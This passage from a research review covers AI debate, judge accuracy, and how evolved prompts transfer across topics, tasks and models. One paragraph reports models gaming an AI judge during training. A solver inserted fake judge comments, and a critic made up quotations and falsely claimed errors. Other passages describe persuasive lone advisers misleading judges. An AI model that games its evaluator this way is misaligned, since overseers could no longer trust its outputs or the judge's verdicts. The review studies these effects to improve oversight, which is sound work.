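| Both sides gain equally | 150 | 100 | 57% |
| Right side gains more | 200 | 50 | 70% |
| Wrong side gains more | 100 | 150 | 43% |

Each of the three changed prompts raises the average rating by 100 points. A search that selects for wins and has every prompt argue both sides would score them equally.

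Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that making debaters more persuasive helped the side defending the right answer more. They also used QuALITY, with a judge who could not read the story. To make debaters more persuasive, they mostly had a model write several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most convincing. Across 20 debaters, those with higher overall ratings had a larger advantage when they defended the right answer. Judges were also more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater argued against each other, even if those judges' preferences had not been used to choose the arguments.

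Selecting for persuasion had the opposite effect with a lone adviser, who argues for one answer without an opponent. Advisers became more persuasive mainly when they argued for wrong answers, and the judge's accuracy fell. The table shows the percentage of questions judges answered correctly with each kind of help.

| Judge | No help | Lone adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48 | 54 | 76 |
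| Person | 60 | 78 | 88 |

Khan and colleagues obtained their results by selecting among outputs, as a prompt search does. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) instead trained a small Llama model on debates against itself, rewarding speeches that made a judge more confident in the speaker's side. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 points, although the training reward did not depend on which answer was right. Training a lone adviser to persuade brought no such gain. Showing the judge two separate advisers, one for each answer, closed most of the accuracy gap between a lone adviser and a debate, so much of debate's advantage came from the judge hearing both sides. But the judge's accuracy rose with the speakers' skill only in debate.

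### When persuasion and truth come apart

These results for lone advisers suggest that persuasion is most dangerous when no opponent responds. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the same for claims about COVID-19 and the climate. A confidently wrong adviser sharply lowered the accuracy of two model judges. Debates were more robust, although the verdicts of one judge, GPT-4o, depended noticeably on which debater spoke first.

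An opponent is less useful if the judge can't check the evidence. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program compared every quotation with the story and marked those that matched, and the judge was told to trust only those. They note that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it was right. The instructions for DebateQD's debaters and judge don't mention any such check. This may be why claims of authority did so well there, but finding out would require a run with verified quotations.

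The opponent must also be able to find the mistake. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debates about programming and logic problems in which one model proposed an answer and another criticised it. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals made no difference. In DebateQD, the judge came from the same model family as the debaters, so the debaters' only clear advantage over it was having read the story.

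Selecting for persuasion can become safer when a capable critic assists the judge. In *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write up to 50 solutions to each problem and simulated best-of-N selection by a weaker judge. On programming problems, choosing from more solutions raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of chosen solutions that were correct. When the judge also read a critique of each solution, choosing from more solutions raised accuracy. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques worked no better than taking an ordinary one. The experiment used only 28 problems across three subjects, so it could easily have missed a small benefit from selecting critiques, but it does not support the idea that both sides need to evolve.

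The critic can exploit the judge too. Kenton and colleagues trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to insert fake comments from the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions less than a third of the way through training. With a critic, these tricks did not come to dominate, and accuracy stayed near its peak. But this worked only after they limited the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. When they weakened the judge, the critic learned to make up quotations and to claim that the solver had misread the problem. Letting the solver reply then made up for much of the judge's weakness, which conflicts with Elasky and colleagues' finding that rebuttals add nothing. However, the two studies used different judges and tasks, and the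 reply brought no advantage with Kenton and colleagues' stronger judge either.

Truth may also have an advantage only because models usually know it. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that, on subjective questions, models are most persuasive when they defend positions they hold, though arguing against those positions sometimes produced more elaborate and better arguments. If the same holds for questions of fact, a model that is wrong about a question would be more convincing on the wrong side, and selecting for persuasiveness could make the judge less accurate on such questions.

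### People as judges

In the most recent large test with people, debate helped less than it did in Khan and colleagues' study. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants began with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy barely changed after talking to a lone adviser, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

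After a debate, people were still wrong about two times in five, compared with half the time for random guessing. The percentages imply about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the adviser group, so the 9-point difference in their final accuracy could be due to chance. The gain within the debate group is better supported, although that group had more room to improve because it started lower.

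Khan and colleagues' judges reached 88%, but they were trained, saw verified quotations, and were the best 21 of 30 recruits. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between the two results.

Model judges did not benefit reliably from the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Nobody had selected these debaters for persuasiveness, so the experiment tests debate without optimisation. It does show that a small model can become a worse judge after reading a stronger model's arguments, which is a risk for any search that uses a small judge to save money.

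Apart from the study of models' own beliefs, these experiments depend on questions with a right answer. A debate about a sugar tax has no known right answer, so a search can measure how often a strategy wins but not whether the better case won. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to separate sound arguments from merely plausible ones in such debates than in mathematics. Researchers could instead evolve prompts on factual questions, keep those that make the judge more accurate, and then use them on open topics. That would work only if the qualities that helped the judge on factual questions also helped on open topics.

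## Whether evolved prompts carry over to new topics, tasks and models

Evolving debate prompts on factual questions and then using them on open topics works only if the prompts transfer, meaning that they keep their advantage when their use changes. A user might take a prompt evolved to win debates about taxes and apply it to other tax debates, to debates about school uniforms, to a different task such as writing a newspaper editorial, or to a new model. The prompt can keep its advantage after one of these changes and lose it after another, just as most of the Core War programs evolved against one opponent lost to others.

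### New questions of the same kind

Most held-out tests, including DebateQD's, change only the questions. The 17 rewritten prompts in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* kept about two-thirds of their apparent gain on new questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the gain fell from 2.9 points on validation questions to 2.6 on test questions, while on the other benchmarks it fell from 15.0 to 8.9.

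Evolving prompts on a small training set can make them worse. In *MAGE* (2026), GEPA evolved prompts using 30 training examples, and those prompts scored 34.0% on new questions, compared with 62.4% for the starting prompt. A score on 30 questions has a standard error of about 9 points, so luck alone would rarely make such a bad prompt look like an improvement. The prompts probably contained rules that helped on the training examples but hurt on other questions.

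Training on more questions doesn't always help, though. Gao, Wang and colleagues (*p1*, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model that writes system prompts. They made almost no progress when they trained on all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. When they trained on only two, accuracy rose from 47.0% to 54.0% on the 2025 competition and from 54.4% to 62.2% on the 2026 competition.

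Gao and colleagues' explanation is that different questions favour different prompts. Suppose one debate prompt wins 80% of tax debates and 20% of debates about uniforms, and another does the reverse. With equal numbers of debates on each topic, both win 50% overall, so a search that averages over the two topics gives them the same score. Gao and colleagues therefore picked the problems on which candidate prompts differed most, after subtracting the differences expected from random variation in the answers.

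The size of the gain depended on the problems and the model. Another pair of problems raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, and the best pair raised it by only 1.4 with a smaller model. Training on a single problem raised accuracy by 0.8 points or lowered it by 2.1, depending on the problem. On IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help with most questions, training on all 64 questions raised the score from 35.0% to 39.5%, while training on one raised it only to 35.4%. Training on fewer questions therefore helped only where the full set gave the search almost no information for choosing between prompts.

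### Why a short, natural prompt should generalise

The more prompts a search compares, the more likely a bad one is to win by luck. There are far fewer short, natural ways to ask for something than long, peculiar ones, so a short prompt that scores well is less likely to have done so by luck.

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, turn this into a bound on a prompt's error. Let *P(p)* be the probability that a language model would write prompt *p* before seeing the test questions. If the prompt has a measured error of *R̂(p)* on *m* questions, a standard version of the bound limits its true error *R(p)* to

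$$R(p) \le \hat{R}(p) + \sqrt{\frac{-\log P(p) + \log (m/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The bound can fail with probability δ. Its second term is an allowance for luck. Probabilities can't add up to more than one, so at most a thousand prompts can each have a probability of one in a thousand or more. A probable prompt needs only a small allowance because few other prompts can be as probable.

Madras and colleagues tested this on hate speech detection. A search that minimised the bound found the prompt "Is this hate speech?", to which the model assigned a probability of about one in 37 million. A search that maximised accuracy found a long question about prejudice, group characteristics and intent to cause harm, with a probability of about one in 10³⁶. With 160 questions and 90% confidence, the formula's allowance for luck is 28 percentage points for the short prompt and 53 for the long one.

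| Prompt | Error during the search | Error on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 13.1% | 11.2% |
| Long | 8.7% | 14.1% |

The long prompt did better than the short one during the search and worse afterwards, as the theory suggests, but the confidence intervals for the test errors overlap. Madras and colleagues, who used a slightly different formula, could guarantee only that the short prompt's error was below 46.8%, which is little better than guessing. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that, for prompts in general, the number of questions needed for a guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the prompt's length.

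Both results assume that the questions in the search and the questions in later use are drawn independently from the same source. A new topic breaks this assumption. For example, a search on tax debates could correctly find that the short, natural instruction "Say what the tax would cost a typical family" helps. The bound would then apply to other tax debates, but not to debates on school uniforms. Even a varied selection set can contain less evidence than it appears to. If a search runs 100 debates on five topics, the relevant sample size for predicting success on a sixth topic is closer to five than to 100.

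### New topics

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (Lumer, Sen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of topic transfer. The agent searches a fixed collection of news articles and writes a report with citations. GEPA rewrote the agent's two prompts, one for the model that plans and writes the report and one for the model that does the research. The reward is zero if the report gives the wrong answer. Otherwise it depends on whether the links work, the cited pages are relevant and support the claims, and the citations are numbered correctly.

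GEPA learned from 24 tasks on 12 topics and chose its final prompts using 24 tasks on 12 others. The test had 500 tasks on 254 topics that appeared in neither set. Questions based on the same article counted as one topic. The average reward rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.107. The new prompts did better on 287 tasks, worse on 147 and the same on 66. Some of the largest losses occurred because the agent, now instructed to put its answer first, committed to a wrong answer where it had previously hedged.

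Lumer and colleagues repeated the search with two more random seeds, and all three runs improved on the starting prompts.

| Run | Gain on the 24 validation tasks | Gain on the 500 test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.202 | 0.079 |
| 2 | 0.290 | 0.130 |
| 3 | 0.147 | 0.112 |

The validation gains are inflated, probably by the winner's curse. They are also a poor guide to how the runs rank on the test set, since the third run had the smallest validation gain but the second-largest test gain.

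The test used the same reward as the search, and mostly the same kind of model judgements about relevance and support. It shows that the prompts earn more of this reward on new topics, but it can't validate the reward itself. Lumer and colleagues checked the judges separately in two ways. One member of the team labelled 48 citations without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with the judge of factual support on 80% of those compared. The team also had Claude Opus 4.8, from a different developer, rescore 12 tasks. The gain was 0.129 by its scores and 0.069 by the original judges' scores on the same tasks. Both checks are encouraging but too small to rule out a shared bias.

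Nearly half of the words in the first run's winning prompts came from training questions and answers copied into them. These copies helped the agent little. The gain on the 24 training questions was 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The copies also can't explain the inflated validation score, because the validation tasks covered different topics.

Lumer and colleagues then deleted the copied answers and two examples, leaving general rules such as making one claim per citation and checking that the cited page supports it. They call the result a hand-written recipe, although it is an edited version of the evolved prompt. On 100 test tasks it scored 0.731, compared with 0.684 for the starting prompts and 0.767 for the full evolved ones. Neither difference is large enough to rule out chance, so it is unclear how much the deleted text contributed.

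The kind of feedback seems to have mattered more. In a separate experiment with two runs per version, GEPA gained 0.075 on new topics with feedback on each part of the reward, and lost 0.021 with only one overall number. With only a number, the model has to guess what went wrong, and a guess based on a few reports may not hold for others. A debate search could ask the judge for separate comments on evidence, relevance and rebuttal.

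### New tasks and the cost of narrow rules

The rules that a model adds to a prompt after a mistake can be broad or narrow. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from counting objects, where a broad rule is to list every item before counting and a narrow one is to count tomatoes as vegetables. Both might fix the same error, but the narrow rule is useless for any question without tomatoes.

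Fu and colleagues define a prompt's inefficiency as its length multiplied by the narrowness of its rules:

$$I(p) = \text{length}(p) \times \big(1-\bar{s}(p)\big)$$

Here *s̄(p)* is the average share of inputs that the rules apply to. A 200-token prompt whose rules apply to 90% of inputs scores 20, while a 600-token prompt whose rules apply to 40% scores 360. In principle, the search should minimise errors plus a penalty proportional to this score.

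TextReg uses language models to approximate the penalty rather than calculate it, because how widely a rule applies is hard to measure. First, a model discards feedback that concerns only a particular example and gives more weight to lessons that have come up before. Next, a model compares each new prompt with the previous one and flags it if it has become much longer or narrower. Finally, the model that writes the next version takes that warning into account while still making the corrections the task needs.

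Fu and colleagues tested evolved prompts on harder or related tasks. They evolved prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven, and did the same with puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them. They also evolved prompts on one set of school maths problems and tested them on two others. They compared TextReg with TextGrad and REVOLVE, two earlier methods that rewrite prompts from written feedback, and with a plain prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives average accuracy over four small models.

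| Prompt | Logic puzzles | Tracking puzzles | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.3 | 54.3 | 91.5 |
| TextGrad | 48.0 | 58.5 | 88.9 |
| REVOLVE | 49.1 | 60.5 | 90.8 |
| TextReg | 54.2 | 66.2 | 91.4 |

Without the penalty, evolved prompts did worse than the plain prompt in two of the three groups. TextReg avoided most of this loss, but it clearly beat the plain prompt only on tracking puzzles. Its headline gain of 11.8 points over TextGrad comes from one model on logic puzzles with five objects, where TextReg scored 57.9%, TextGrad 46.1% and the plain prompt 57.0%. Of those 11.8 points, 10.9 are the amount by which TextGrad fell below the plain prompt.

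These results also don't separate transfer to new tasks from transfer to new models. The search ran the prompts on a fifth model, Qwen2.5-7B, so every test changed both the model and the task. A rule that failed might have been too narrow for the new puzzles or unsuitable for the new model.

Chess provides a test in which only the task changes. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) evolved prompts on chess puzzles, then had three of the improved models play up to ten moves against Stockfish, a strong chess program. They measured how much worse each move was than the best one available. On average, this gap shrank slightly for all three models, but chance could explain the difference. Two of the models were checkmated less often, in 15 of 60 games instead of 23. With only 30 games per prompt, the study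 could have missed a modest benefit. Using a debate prompt selected on single speeches in a whole debate is a similar change of task, because the speaker also has to decide which points to defend and which to drop.

### Which edits help which tasks

Even broad advice can help with one task and hurt with another, so a search can't safely keep every broad rule. Gong and Wen (2026), in *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, looked for such patterns in the records of prompt searches. Their main analysis covers 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts. For each kind of edit, they compared the change in accuracy when a rewrite contained it with the change when it didn't, adjusting for differences between the earlier prompts, such as length. Four patterns remained statistically significant after they corrected for testing many combinations.

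| Edit | Tasks | Difference in accuracy change |
|---|---|---|
| Adds reminders such as "make sure to" | Mathematics | −10.3 points |
| Asks for brevity or simplicity | Logic | −8.3 points |
| Asks the model to monitor its own reasoning | Step-by-step sequences | +6.2 points |
| Adds redundant or irrelevant material | Step-by-step sequences | −6.0 points |

A plausible cause of the second pattern is that a model told to be brief skips steps it needs. But the evidence comes from searches that had already been run, and Gong and Wen don't claim to have shown cause and effect. A search may add reminders when a prompt is already doing badly, and one rewrite usually changes several things at once. The mathematics result comes mostly from one set of problems, where the unadjusted difference was 27.7 points, compared with 1.9 on the other set.

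Length alone doesn't explain the harm. On the step-by-step sequences, edits that increased the word count were associated with a gain of 9.7 points, and edits that added irrelevant material with a loss. This supports TextReg's decision to penalise length and narrowness together, and is a reason not to judge a debate prompt only by word count.

### New models

Lesort and colleagues also ran the broadest test of transfer between models. They used eight models, six methods of prompt optimisation and 1,118 chess puzzles, half for the search and half for testing. Every search started from the same instruction to find the best move. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven models, unchanged, to the other seven models. They had no prompt from the eighth model because no search had improved on the starting instruction.

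Of the 49 transfers, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 changed nothing. The prompt with the largest gain on its original model came from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and it lowered accuracy on five of the seven other models. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a model that chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing its answer, raised accuracy on all seven others, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, more than any of the six methods achieved when run on DeepSeek directly. A search that kept only the prompt with the largest gain on its original model would have discarded the Jev prompt, which transferred best.

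The gains on the model each prompt was evolved for are probably somewhat inflated, because Lesort and colleagues picked each model's prompt by its best single result on the test puzzles. Many of the transfer effects are also small. But the losses when other models used Flash Lite's prompt show that a prompt that really helps one model can hurt others. The method that worked best for Flash Lite produced prompts consisting mostly of worked examples, which may suit some models better than others, though the researchers didn't test this explanation.

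*APO-DD* (Takada, Okatsu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well two parts of a prompt transfer between models, the instructions and the format in which the model sees its input. The task was to sort the messages in a busy chat room into separate conversations. The researchers used GEPA with Qwen3.5-9B to evolve the two parts, separately or together, and then gave the results to Gemma-4-12B. Evolved formats improved Qwen's score in all four task setups, but in most of them Gemma scored lower than it had with the starting prompt. Evolved instructions helped Qwen less reliably, but they helped Gemma in all three cases where the search had changed them.

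The best format for Qwen also ranked first on two other collections of chats, one on new subjects and one from a different platform. However, evolved formats mostly failed with a new model. Takada and colleagues ran each search only once, so another run might produce a format that suits both models.

Other studies also find that prompts carry over unevenly between models. In *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026), a grammar-correction prompt tuned on Gemini raised Claude's score from 57.6 to 58.4 but cut Qwen3-8B's from 50.7 to 23.6. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), moving prompts between models lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on a test of whether one statement follows from another.

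Prompts have transferred better from cheap models to stronger ones. In *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran GEPA with a cheap model answering the questions and a strong model rewriting the prompts, then tested the final prompts on more expensive models. In 36 of 48 comparisons, these prompts did at least as well as prompts evolved on the expensive model itself, and the search cost 5.6 to 54 times less. However, in the ordinary searches the target model also rewrote the prompts, so the cheap search often had a stronger writer. A further experiment traced the benefit mainly to the writer. The prompts from the cheap search were also longer and more explicit, which may help because a stronger model can follow instructions that a weaker one needed spelled out.

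Prompts may also carry over better between models of the same family. The prompt that Gao and colleagues trained on two mathematics problems also improved a larger Qwen model. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) evolved prompts on a small Qwen model to make its writing more varied, and these prompts improved two larger Qwen models on all six measures of variety and novelty. Prompts from two other model families gave the small Qwen model only about two-thirds of the gain in variety that its own prompts did.

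None of these studies tested debate, where a prompt has to suit the judge as well as the speaker. Replacing either model can remove the evolved prompt's advantage. The safest check is to run both the evolved and original prompts with the new model on topics the search never used.
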